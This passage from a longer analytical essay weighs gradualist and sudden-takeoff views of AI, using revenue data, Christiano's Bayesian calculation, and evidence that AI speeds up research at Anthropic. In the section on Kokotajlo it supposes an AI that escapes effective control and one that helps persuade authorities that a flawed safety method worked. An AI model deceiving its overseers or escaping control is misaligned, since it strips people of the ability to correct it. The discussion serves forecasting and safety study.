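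OpenAI had reported a very different result a month earlier. Its test, GDPval, has professionals compare an AI's work with an expert's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. They judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in about 48 percent of cases, and a newer model reached about 71 percent in December 2025. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the result is usually a document. The freelance projects were longer and often needed several kinds of software. AI was therefore close to experts on well-defined tasks, although it could rarely deliver a whole project that a client would pay for.

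Today's agents are far better than those of 2025, so the 2.5 percent is out of date. But reliability remains a problem even in coding. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's changes, and the best result in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison was 49.1 percent.

Long tasks are hard because mistakes add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it finishes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it has about an even chance of getting through 69 steps. By the same reasoning, an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person eight hours would complete 99 percent of tasks only if they took a person about seven minutes or less. This model is too pessimistic for programming, where an agent can run a test, notice its mistake and try again. It is more realistic for work where the agent gets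 no sign that an early step went wrong. People may therefore still check almost everything an agent does, even if it has an impressive record on day-long tasks.

### Why firms say they don't use AI

Firms that don't use AI rarely give regulation as their main reason. When the US Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2023–24, the most common reason was that AI didn't apply to their business. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 39 percent of firms said it was difficult to identify uses for AI, 21 percent mentioned cost and 16 percent a lack of expertise. In Eurostat's surveys, firms that had considered AI but didn't use it most often cited a lack of expertise, though many were unsure about the legal consequences.

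These answers are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they are biased. A firm that has never tried AI can't know how often it would make mistakes, so firms that use AI are more likely to report unreliability. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, nearly a third of respondents at organizations using AI said that inaccurate output had caused some harm.

A widely quoted 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project found that 95 percent of organizations got no measurable return from generative AI. It attributed this to tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit into existing work, and explicitly played down regulation. The 95 percent figure is based on a small number of interviews and survey answers, so it is a poor estimate of how often projects fail, but the report's explanation is consistent with the trials in customer service and coding.

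### The pace of organizational change

A third explanation is that the speed at which people and organizations change matters more than law or AI's mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued this in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to arrive more slowly. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable work and on open-ended work, so their view overlaps with the unreliability explanation.

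Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) asked why productivity was growing slowly while AI was improving fast. They considered false hopes for AI, mismeasurement, and gains that went to a few firms at others' expense, but thought slow implementation was the most likely reason. This argument's weakness is that it can explain away almost any delay. Nine years later, a skeptic could say that false hopes fit the evidence just as well.

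One way to test the organizational explanation is to compare firms that have the same AI, face the same laws and do similar work. Large differences between them would point to organization. Young firms have fewer old procedures to replace, and Census Bureau researchers found in early 2024 that they were more likely than older firms to use AI. Ramp's heaviest-spending customers spend hundreds of times as much on AI per employee as its typical customer, though some of them are buying AI for their own products. Both patterns support the explanation, but young firms may also have more enthusiastic managers or more work that suits AI.

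If organizational change is the main cause of delay, Yudkowsky was more right about how slowly the economy would move than about why. He included company bureaucracy in his argument but emphasized law. Christiano can reply that better AI should shorten this kind of delay. An agent that can read a firm's manuals, use its software and ask sensible questions requires less reorganization than one that needs custom-built connections to every system. The fast growth of coding agents supports him, but programmers already kept their work in a form an agent could read and test.

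### When the causes combine

Regulation and unreliability often make each other worse. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because its website's chatbot had given him wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. This kind of liability costs a company almost nothing if its chatbot is nearly always right, but a great deal if the chatbot is often wrong.

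The same applies to the $20,000 mistake in the letter example. If AI makes mistakes in 5 percent of letters, the firm loses $60 per letter by using it. If better AI cuts the rate to 1 percent, the average cost of uncaught mistakes falls from $100 to $20 per letter, and the firm gains $20 per letter under the same law. A regulator who saw firms start using AI then might think the law had never been an obstacle, while a firm that had decided against AI earlier would have blamed liability.

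So better AI should remove many of the obstacles to deployment without a change in the law, especially in office work. It will help less where people object to AI because it works well. The drivers in Massachusetts were defending their jobs, and a lower crash rate makes robotaxis a bigger threat to those jobs. As AI becomes more reliable, the remaining obstacles may look more like the ones Yudkowsky described.

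## How strongly does AI revenue favor the gradualists?

AI revenue favors the gradualists, but only moderately. By a method that Christiano proposed in 2023, sales of about $108 billion a year should roughly triple the odds of the gradualist view against the discontinuity view, which would move an undecided person from 50 to about 75 percent confidence in gradualism. The result depends heavily on how much revenue believers in a discontinuity expected AI to make before it happened. Under assumptions that better fit Yudkowsky's 2021 statements, the odds rise by a factor of less than two.

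### Christiano's calculation

Christiano described the method in *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong. He wanted a test that would give results early, because both sides expect AI to have little effect on total output until fairly close to explosive growth. So he asked how large AI's yearly economic impact would become before AI could double world output every year.

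Gradualists expect general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. People who expect a jump think the figure will be smaller, but they hadn't given a number. Christiano guessed that it lay between $10 million, roughly what ten people in a basement might earn, and $10 trillion, just short of the gradualist figure. He gave each of the six factors of ten in that range one-sixth of the probability. Under that guess, a jump was as likely to come when revenue was between $10 million and $100 million as when it was between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

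Each time revenue grows tenfold without a takeoff, a sixth of the discontinuity view's original probability is gone. The gradualists lose nothing, since they expected revenue to pass through every one of these levels. When revenue reaches *R* dollars a year, the odds in favor of gradualism have been multiplied by

6/(13 − log₁₀ *R*)

where 13 stands for $10 trillion, or 10¹³ dollars. At $1 billion (10⁹) a third of the range is gone and the multiplier is 6/4, or 3/2. At $100 billion two-thirds is gone and the multiplier is 3.

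Christiano later offered to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, which was about the size of the world economy. The range then covers seven factors of ten, and the multiplier becomes 7/(14 − log₁₀ *R*). The table shows both versions and the resulting probability of gradualism for someone who began at 50 percent.

| Yearly revenue | Multiplier, top at $10 trillion | Gradualism | Multiplier, top at $100 trillion | Gradualism |
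|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 60% | 1.4 | 58% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 67% | 1.75 | 64% |
| $100 billion | 3 | 75% | 2.33 | 70% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 86% | 3.5 | 78% |

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning revenue at an annual rate of $108 billion, which gives a multiplier of 3.05 with the lower top and 2.36 with the higher one. Errors in the revenue figure have little effect on the multiplier. With the lower top, using the roughly $83 billion that the two companies will probably earn in 2026 as a whole gives 2.9, and doubling the $108 billion to allow for AI sold by Google, Microsoft and others gives 3.6.

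Christiano thought spending might be a better measure than revenue, because revenue depends on whether a transaction takes place inside one company or between two. For example, Google earns no separate revenue when it uses its own model in its search engine. Using the capital spending that the four largest technology companies plan for 2026 would give a multiplier of about 5. But most of that money is being spent in the hope of future sales, so revenue seems a fairer measure of AI's economic impact so far.

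The starting odds also have to predate the evidence. Someone who chose even odds in 2023, knowing that AI revenue was already about $1 billion a year, should multiply those odds by only about 2 for the growth since then.

### Evidence that mostly points one way

Christiano anticipated the complaint that, under this method, revenue could never be evidence for a sudden takeoff. He compared it to a disagreement between Alice, who thinks the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob, who thinks it will end at some random moment before then. Bob's view unavoidably becomes a little less likely with each day that the world doesn't end.

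Bob's view gains if the world does end early, and the discontinuity view likewise gains if a sudden takeoff comes early. Someone who accepts the even spread and is now 75 percent confident in gradualism still gives the discontinuity view 25 percent. About half of that is for a jump before AI revenue grows another tenfold, to $1 trillion. So this person should see about a one-in-eight chance of a sudden takeoff before revenue reaches that level, which would take less than two years if revenue quadrupled annually. Under this method, gradualism gains a little support each time revenue grows without a jump, but would lose far more if a jump occurred.

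### Whether the discontinuity view predicts anything about chatbots

Steven Byrnes, who expects a fast takeoff, objected that Christiano had attributed to him a prediction he had not made. Byrnes does not think large language models are an early form of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much revenue they will earn. Having no prediction is different from considering every level of revenue equally likely.

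Byrnes drew an analogy to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't determine how long half of a sample of tritium takes to decay. It would be silly, he argued, to treat the law as an implicit prediction spread evenly from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and sillier to count the measured half-life against it. A physicist would work out the half-life from other knowledge. Byrnes said he would likewise forecast language-model revenue from what the models can do and how large the relevant markets are.

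Christiano replied that this defense works for a theory of AGI but not for a claim about takeoff speed. If AI systems that aren't AGI transform the world first, then takeoff was slow, whatever AGI turns out to be. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect the impact of other AI to stay below some level. Byrnes might think that level is somewhere between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case an impact below $1 trillion wouldn't count against him, but a large enough one would.

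Christiano's reply seems right, with an exception he pointed out himself. Someone may think AGI will arrive too soon for other AI to become large. This person needs no opinion on how much language models could eventually earn, and the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive.

Byrnes suggested another possibility, that AI short of AGI might grow to matter as much as the internet, cars or the printing press, and then level off. That would be a huge change by ordinary standards, but it might not affect how people should prepare for AGI. He saw two reasons to care about a slow takeoff. Smaller failures would come first and resemble the dangerous ones, and AGI would arrive in a world so changed that present plans would make little sense. He thought language models could become as important as the internet without either of these happening.

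Christiano then asked where the leveling off would happen, and what principle made $1 trillion possible but $10 trillion impossible. Byrnes replied about a week later that he thought language models were very good at recombining ideas people already had, but poor at inventing new concepts, noticing contradictions in their own beliefs and permanently learning from both. A system that did these things reliably could keep building on its own discoveries, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. He expected language models to level off as assistants to skilled people and a different kind of system to take off.

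That is a real principle, but Byrnes kept most of the details private and did not derive a dollar figure from it. AI now beats specialists at some kinds of mathematics, so the claim that language models mainly recombine existing ideas is harder to defend than it was in 2023. The claim about permanent learning has held up better. Byrnes still held his main conclusion two years later, in *Foom & Doom 1*.

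### Whether a large AI industry was always obvious

Byrnes also argued that the early part of Christiano's range should never have counted in the gradualists' favor. The translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had used the free website Babel Fish in the 1990s even though it was bad, so nobody reasonable could have predicted that AI would stay below $1 billion a year forever. In his view, gradualists deserve almost no credit for predicting that AI would pass $1 billion, because that was obvious, unlike their controversial prediction that it would pass $100 trillion.

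Christiano answered that people could reasonably have doubted beforehand that training a network to imitate human text would produce the technology behind that revenue, which held customer support conversations, wrote marketing copy and helped programmers. It was still unclear in 2023 whether such systems could fix difficult bugs or design other AI systems. He didn't know where the line between these systems and "real" thinking was supposed to be, so he spread his uncertainty widely. If AI kept getting more useful each year, he would grow more skeptical that there was a line. He added that someone "shameless enough" could look back at each new ability and call it shallow right up to the end.

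Byrnes partly agreed. He thought that everyone surprised by language models, himself included, should change their minds somewhat, but that the revenue figure added little further evidence. A billion dollars was a tiny part of an information technology industry worth more than $1 trillion, and he was mainly surprised that the figure was so low.

Revenue has since grown about a hundredfold, which surprised even well-informed people. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, the researcher Ege Erdil recalls suggesting that the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. He later came to expect this by 2028 or 2029, which was still too late. Christiano did better, guessing in 2023 that revenue would reach $10 billion a year within two or three years, if not sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that rate in 2025.

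Erdil's forecast supports both sides, though. He was wrong about how soon AI companies would earn $100 billion, but he thought the industry could plausibly reach that size without a sudden takeoff. If many people who doubted the gradualist story would have agreed, Byrnes's objection applies to most of the first four factors of ten, not only to the first billion.

### Predicting a level is not predicting a date

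Christiano wrote that gradualism "basically implied" the growth in AI revenue. It did imply that revenue would pass $100 billion a year at some point before takeoff, but not that this would happen by 2026. His own 2021 guess about revenue from coding tools was far too low. For a stricter test, we would compare the probabilities each side would have given in 2021 that AI would earn over $100 billion a year by late 2026 and that takeoff would not have happened by then. Nobody recorded such probabilities, but if gradualists would have said 20 percent and their opponents 10 percent, for example, the odds favoring gradualism over the opposing view should double.

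Another commenter in the thread made the related point that Yudkowsky had thought AGI might arrive at any time, however fast revenue grew. On this view, the evidence counted against him only because AGI had not arrived yet, and it supported people who thought AGI was impossible as much as it supported Christiano. Christiano agreed that this was roughly equivalent to his argument. But he wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and preferred to say that Yudkowsky expected weak AI to have little impact.

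The commenter was right that a third view matters. Some people expect AI to become a big but ordinary industry, with AGI far off or impossible, and they would find $108 billion a year no more surprising than gradualists do. If someone starts with a one-third probability for each view and applies Christiano's multiplier against the discontinuity view alone, gradualism and the "ordinary industry" view each rise from 33 percent to only 43 percent. Revenue won't favor one of these two views over the other until it levels off or grows far beyond what ordinary industries earn.

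Fast revenue growth is also evidence that deep learning will transform the world, which is awkward for gradualists. In the 2023 thread, Christiano estimated that the rapid growth of revenue and investment was almost certain if large deep learning systems were going to transform the world, and had perhaps a 25 percent chance if they weren't. On that estimate, the growth multiplies the odds of transformation by about four. He said his own probability that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to transformation had risen from 25 to 50 percent, which triples the odds.

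But this is a different claim from gradualism. The same revenue growth can make Christiano more right about how much AI earns before takeoff while making him less likely to win by his own growth criterion, because an early transformation leaves little time for a four-year doubling.

### How much a factor of two or three should matter

Christiano complained in 2023 that people who expected a fast takeoff, particularly Yudkowsky, were not acknowledging the evidence. A commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that he divides thinking into a weak kind, which doesn't grow into general intelligence, and a strong kind, which does. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky would change his mind if a language model showed signs of the strong kind, but he learns little about this division from the weak kind selling well. Even if AI revenue favored the gradualists by a factor of four, someone who had been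 very confident in a fast takeoff would still be fairly confident in it, so an outsider might notice no change.

The arithmetic supports the commenter. Tripling the odds would raise a 5 percent probability of gradualism to about 14 percent, so a person who started at 5 percent would still think a fast takeoff was much more likely.

Christiano replied that a factor of two is usually about as much evidence as anyone gets when choosing between realistic views of a messy subject. Ten such factors would move someone from 99.9 percent confidence to 50 percent, so ignoring a couple of them every few years adds up. He also thought Yudkowsky held others to a stricter standard than himself. Yudkowsky had criticized people for giving only a 50 percent chance that the response to Covid would be as inept as it was, and that mistake also amounts to a factor of two. Christiano also asked which tasks the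 weak kind of thinking could never do, because he had seen only vague descriptions of how it differs from the stronger kind.

Yudkowsky can reasonably remain confident in his view, but the evidence from AI revenue is large enough that he should be able to say how much it has changed his confidence, or what revenue figure would change it.

### Which assumptions fit Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky never gave a probability distribution for AI revenue, but in 2021 he considered trillions in revenue nearly ruled out and could imagine a hundred-billion-dollar chatbot industry. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said his view allowed for a world-ending system with no close predecessor that had earned a trillion dollars. He expected this especially if AGI came early.

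The table compares four ways of distributing the discontinuity view's probability across bands, each spreading it evenly on a log scale within a band. The fourth is an attempt to match these remarks, and its percentages are only illustrative.

| Highest yearly revenue expected before a jump | Multiplier at $108 billion | Multiplier at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.1 | 6 |
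| 10% below $100 billion, 90% from $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| All from $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 40% below $100 billion, 45% from there to $1 trillion, 15% from $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1.7 | 6.7 |

If most of the probability is between $100 billion and $10 trillion, as in the second row, the revenue so far is almost no evidence, and someone who began undecided would move only to 53 percent. But that row gives a 45 percent chance that AI earns more than $1 trillion before a jump, and the third row makes it certain. Neither row matches the view of a man who thought revenue in the trillions before a jump was nearly prohibited.

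Christiano's even spread works better for high revenues, since it gives a one-sixth chance of more than $1 trillion, but it also gives a two-thirds chance that AI never reaches $100 billion, a figure Yudkowsky could easily imagine it reaching. He would not have ruled out low figures either, since he thought an odd prototype might end the world before AI had earned much. The fourth row therefore seems closest. Using that row, an undecided person would be at 63 percent today. The multiplier was only 1.25 in 2023, when revenue was $1 billion, so Yudkowsky had less to acknowledge then than Christiano thought.

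Much of the revenue comes from programming, where Yudkowsky had thought a jump in income was relatively likely. This weakens the evidence for the gradualists a little more.

Further revenue growth would be much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's view than the growth so far. Growth from $108 billion to $1 trillion would multiply the odds in favor of the gradualists by almost four under the fourth row, compared with about two under Christiano's even spread. If AI revenue passes $1 trillion without a takeoff, and the money comes from many industries instead of one that regulators overlooked, a fairly clear prediction of Yudkowsky's will have been wrong.

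## Could a sudden takeoff still follow a large AI industry?

A sudden takeoff could still follow a large AI industry, because it would come from AI automating AI research, which a few companies can do without waiting for customers to adopt it. AI already seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic by about 70 percent, and some forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human researchers in 2027. At recent growth rates, AI revenue would still be about 1 percent of world output or less by then. AI could therefore improve smoothly and still take off before the economy has time to change.

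### Why research doesn't need customers

An AI company can use AI in its own research with few of the obstacles that slow its customers down. It owns or rents the computers, most of the work is code and experiments that software can run, and it can use a new model before selling it. Regulation and company bureaucracy, which Yudkowsky expected to keep AI's economic impact small, also slow this research much less.

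AI companies may also use their best models internally for months before selling them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Sales figures don't measure how much these models contribute to a company's research.

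A large industry can even bring a sudden takeoff closer, because revenue pays for more computing power, as Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Christiano expected heavy investment to reduce the chance of a sudden takeoff, since rich competitors make it hard for anyone to pull far ahead. That argument is weaker once AI speeds up research. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If its AI makes research ten times faster, then in the six months before the rival reaches the same stage, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

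### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should care about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen well before an AI visibly takes over, and possibly before AI has any noticeable effect on world output.

He mainly argues that AI's capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but that the two may require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and companies have to design products, build factories and win customers. Gaining political influence might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

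If an AI's developers had used a faulty safety method, the AI might not need to seize a government, either. It would only have to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be arguing this already. Kokotajlo also imagines superpowers keeping their best AI off the market, and research moving so fast that by the time one invention goes on sale, a far more dangerous one exists.

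Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift without an economic boom. The analogy is loose, as he acknowledges. The conquests took generations, and epidemics killed much of the population of the Americas, which has no obvious counterpart in AI.

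Kokotajlo would instead judge a takeoff by the conditions just before the point of no return. He would call it slow if there have been smaller failures to learn from, AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several groups are competing, and the world is already changing in strange ways. He describes a slow takeoff in which world growth goes from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between, because businesses need years to deploy AI and research moves faster than they do. This takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's criterion, under which a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

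A takeoff can also count as slow even if people lose control of AI before growth speeds up. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government and a technology company build an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon escapes effective control, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one year, which meets the criterion for a slow takeoff.

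Late 2026 looks more like the first scenario, with profitable AI, several strong competitors, widespread alarm and ordinary growth. Kokotajlo makes a convincing case that ordinary GDP growth is poor reassurance, though he doesn't claim that the point of no return must come before growth accelerates. But his conditions are much harder to measure than output, so people could disagree even afterward about whether they had been met.

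### The gradualist reply

A commenter on LessWrong was willing to bet at 2:1 odds that Christiano's four-year doubling would not come first. If that meant risking two dollars to win one, the commenter must have thought the criterion had at least a two-in-three chance of failing. Such a bet is hard to arrange because the winner may not survive to collect. The commenter argued that people who expected a jump had always expected it to come when AI could do AI research, so smooth progress before then was only mildly surprising.

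Gradualists reply that before a system can improve itself quickly, a predecessor will improve itself slowly and already be profitable. They expect an AI that makes research twice as fast to come before one that makes it ten times faster, and the owner of the earlier AI can sell it to every company that employs programmers. Kokotajlo says Christiano heard his argument and still expected economic output to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought companies would develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so each generation could affect the economy before a substantially better one arrived.

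The predecessor already exists, and it is profitable in the sense that customers pay a lot for it. Claude speeds up Anthropic's research and brings in revenue at a rate of $68 billion a year. Other evidence suggests that AI has become more useful to customers as it has become more useful for research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made three estimates of when AI would automate coding at the leading company, one based on the length of tasks AI can complete, one on how much it speeds up programmers, and one on revenue. They were surprised that all three gave similar dates.

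However, a predecessor that earns money can transform the economy only if it has time to spread before its successor arrives.

### The race in numbers

OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue is about 0.1 percent of world output. As a rough measure of AI output, suppose this share grows by a factor of *m* each year. The time it needs to reach 10 percent, a hundred times as much, is

years = ln(100)/ln(*m*)

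The table starts from December 2026.

| Yearly growth in AI's share | Years to reach 10% | Date | Share at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 6.6 | mid-2033 | 0.2% |
| Triples | 4.2 | early 2031 | 0.3% |
| Quadruples | 3.3 | spring 2030 | 0.4% |
| Grows eightfold | 2.2 | early 2029 | 0.8% |

The leading companies' revenue roughly tripled in 2024 and quadrupled in 2025, and Todd put its annualized growth in early 2026 at eightfold. The 48 percent quarterly growth in the third quarter of 2026 equals a little under fivefold a year. Quadrupling each year is therefore a reasonable guess for the near future, though few industries this large keep growing nearly that fast.

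Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo. They all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

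If they are right, research automation comes before AI has a large economic impact at every growth rate in the table. Revenue may understate what AI produces, but even if AI already accounted for 1 percent of world output and that share quadrupled every year, it would not reach 10 percent until mid-2028. The gradualist prediction will hold only if AI research isn't automated until about 2030, or if AI's economic impact grows much faster than it has so far.

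But these forecasts have moved a lot. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10 percent chance of late 2070 or later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

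### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

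Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

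METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In their own model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 had been below 4 percent. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

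Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. But METR took no payment for the work, and its conclusion was less convenient for Anthropic than what the company had told the public. In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the speed-up might already exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in that version.

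The doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by July. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

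Anthropic's other figures show AI taking over more of the work. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. For the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how people and AI did them (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). A separate copy of Claude then graded the level of automation.

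An AI grader may overstate AI's contribution, and a count of tasks doesn't show which ones matter most. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is more informative than the level, if the grading stayed the same.

Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. Tom's Hardware put its share of merged code at over 80 percent in June, and Infobae reported that it passed 90 percent in September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

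Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each idea needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then at most double their output. Eight times as much code therefore means that they are writing more code per idea or that the other work limits them less than assumed. Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the eightfold increase still implies that AI has plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

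Anthropic's staff estimate larger gains when surveyed, but in a May review, METR (2026) warned that such surveys provide little evidence, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's November estimate doesn't have this weakness because it measures how fast the models improve.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than a doubling of research work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in its assessment. AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Say that computing power adds *c* to yearly progress and better methods add *s*. If total progress doubles while *c* stays the same, better methods have to add

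2(*s* + *c*) − *c* = 2*s* + *c*

That is 2.5 times as much as before if *c* is half of *s*, and three times as much if the two are equal.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that

research = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

Tripling research with the same computers requires nine times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, because it is uncertain how much AI has sped up the development of better methods. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labor today may be about tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold. A tenfold increase is like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which is better than hiring ten times as many people because people on large teams get in each other's way.

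The outlook depends heavily on how well extra labor can make up for scarce computing power. The table compares Cotra's formula with a stricter one in which the two are poorer substitutes. It uses the bottleneck setting from Davidson's model, with equal weight on each:

research = (½ × labor^(−½) + ½ × computing power^(−½))^(−2)

| Research labor multiplied by | Research under Cotra's formula | Research with Davidson's bottleneck |
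|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Without limit | Without limit | 4 times |

A tenfold increase in labor fits METR's estimate fairly well under both formulas, so it isn't yet clear from the evidence which is closer to the truth. Under Cotra's formula, research keeps speeding up as AI does more of it, but under the one with the stricter bottleneck, research can't go more than four times as fast until the company gets more chips, which come from factories that take years to build.

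Programmers in general seem to face an even tighter limit. Demirer and colleagues' estimate implied that unlimited code would raise the output of finished software by only about a quarter. If METR is right, that limit already doesn't apply to AI research, perhaps because researchers can tell quickly whether a change has improved a model, while app developers also have to attract users.

### Davidson's model and its successors

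Davidson's 2023 model shows how continuous progress can still be fast. It measures AI systems by *effective compute*, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better methods. Davidson estimated that a system able to do all human jobs would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them, most likely 10,000 times. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years.

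The model then adds feedback. Better AI attracts more investment, which buys more chips, and it also does more of the research on chips and software, so each system helps produce the next one sooner. No new kind of intelligence appears at any point in the model. Davidson's central estimate for crossing the whole gap was about three years, and he expected AI far beyond human ability within about another year.

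The last stretch is so fast because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Davidson calculated that by the time a company can train a human-level system, a tenth of the training hardware could run about 100 million copies. He assumed that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take 4 million years of human research. The copies would do that in less than a month if nothing else slowed them down.

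Davidson expected an AI investment boom around 2034 and human-level AI in the early 2040s. The boom came about a decade earlier than he expected, which makes his estimate of a three-year transition more relevant to the economic dispute but doesn't confirm it.

Later models put more weight on software. A newer, simpler model by Davidson predicts about one year to superintelligence if better software can keep research accelerating without more chips. Lifland and colleagues used this model, their own larger model and several simple extrapolations to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got typical dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. In August they had changed their own model to include the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from better methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

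Christiano's 2021 example, in which the pace of research doubles, then doubles again in six months and again in three, shows how little time a smooth takeoff may take. If every doubling took half as long as the one before, they would add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

Every system in this series has a slightly weaker predecessor, as gradualists expect. Real research would run into physical limits before the end of the series, but its pace would first rise from double to 16 times normal in ten and a half months, a period an insurer could spend connecting AI to its payment systems.

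### Why short timelines defeat the 2018 criterion

If superintelligent AI arrives in 2028 and world output begins its first one-year doubling in January 2029, meeting Christiano's criterion would require growth of about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028, after about 3 percent a year in 2025 and 2026. Almost nobody expects such growth, and without it the criterion would not be met even if AI had improved smoothly.

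Gradualists would then have been right about AI's capabilities but wrong about its economic impact, and the economic prediction is the part of their view that matters for warning and preparation. A company could see research speed up gradually, while most of the world would see ordinary economic growth until that speedup was nearly complete.

The criterion could be met even if people were already unable to change course. Even a superintelligent AI might need several years to build factories and power stations, so output could double over four years before it doubled in one, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of the expensive AGI.

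### What to watch before then

Revenue and GDP are slow guides to a takeoff that starts in research. Some other observations could separate the two views earlier.

| | Favors the gradualist view | Favors a jump before broad economic impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Stays near twice the old rate for several years | Passes four times the old rate within about a year |
| Best models | Companies sell them soon after they start using them | Companies keep them for research for many months |
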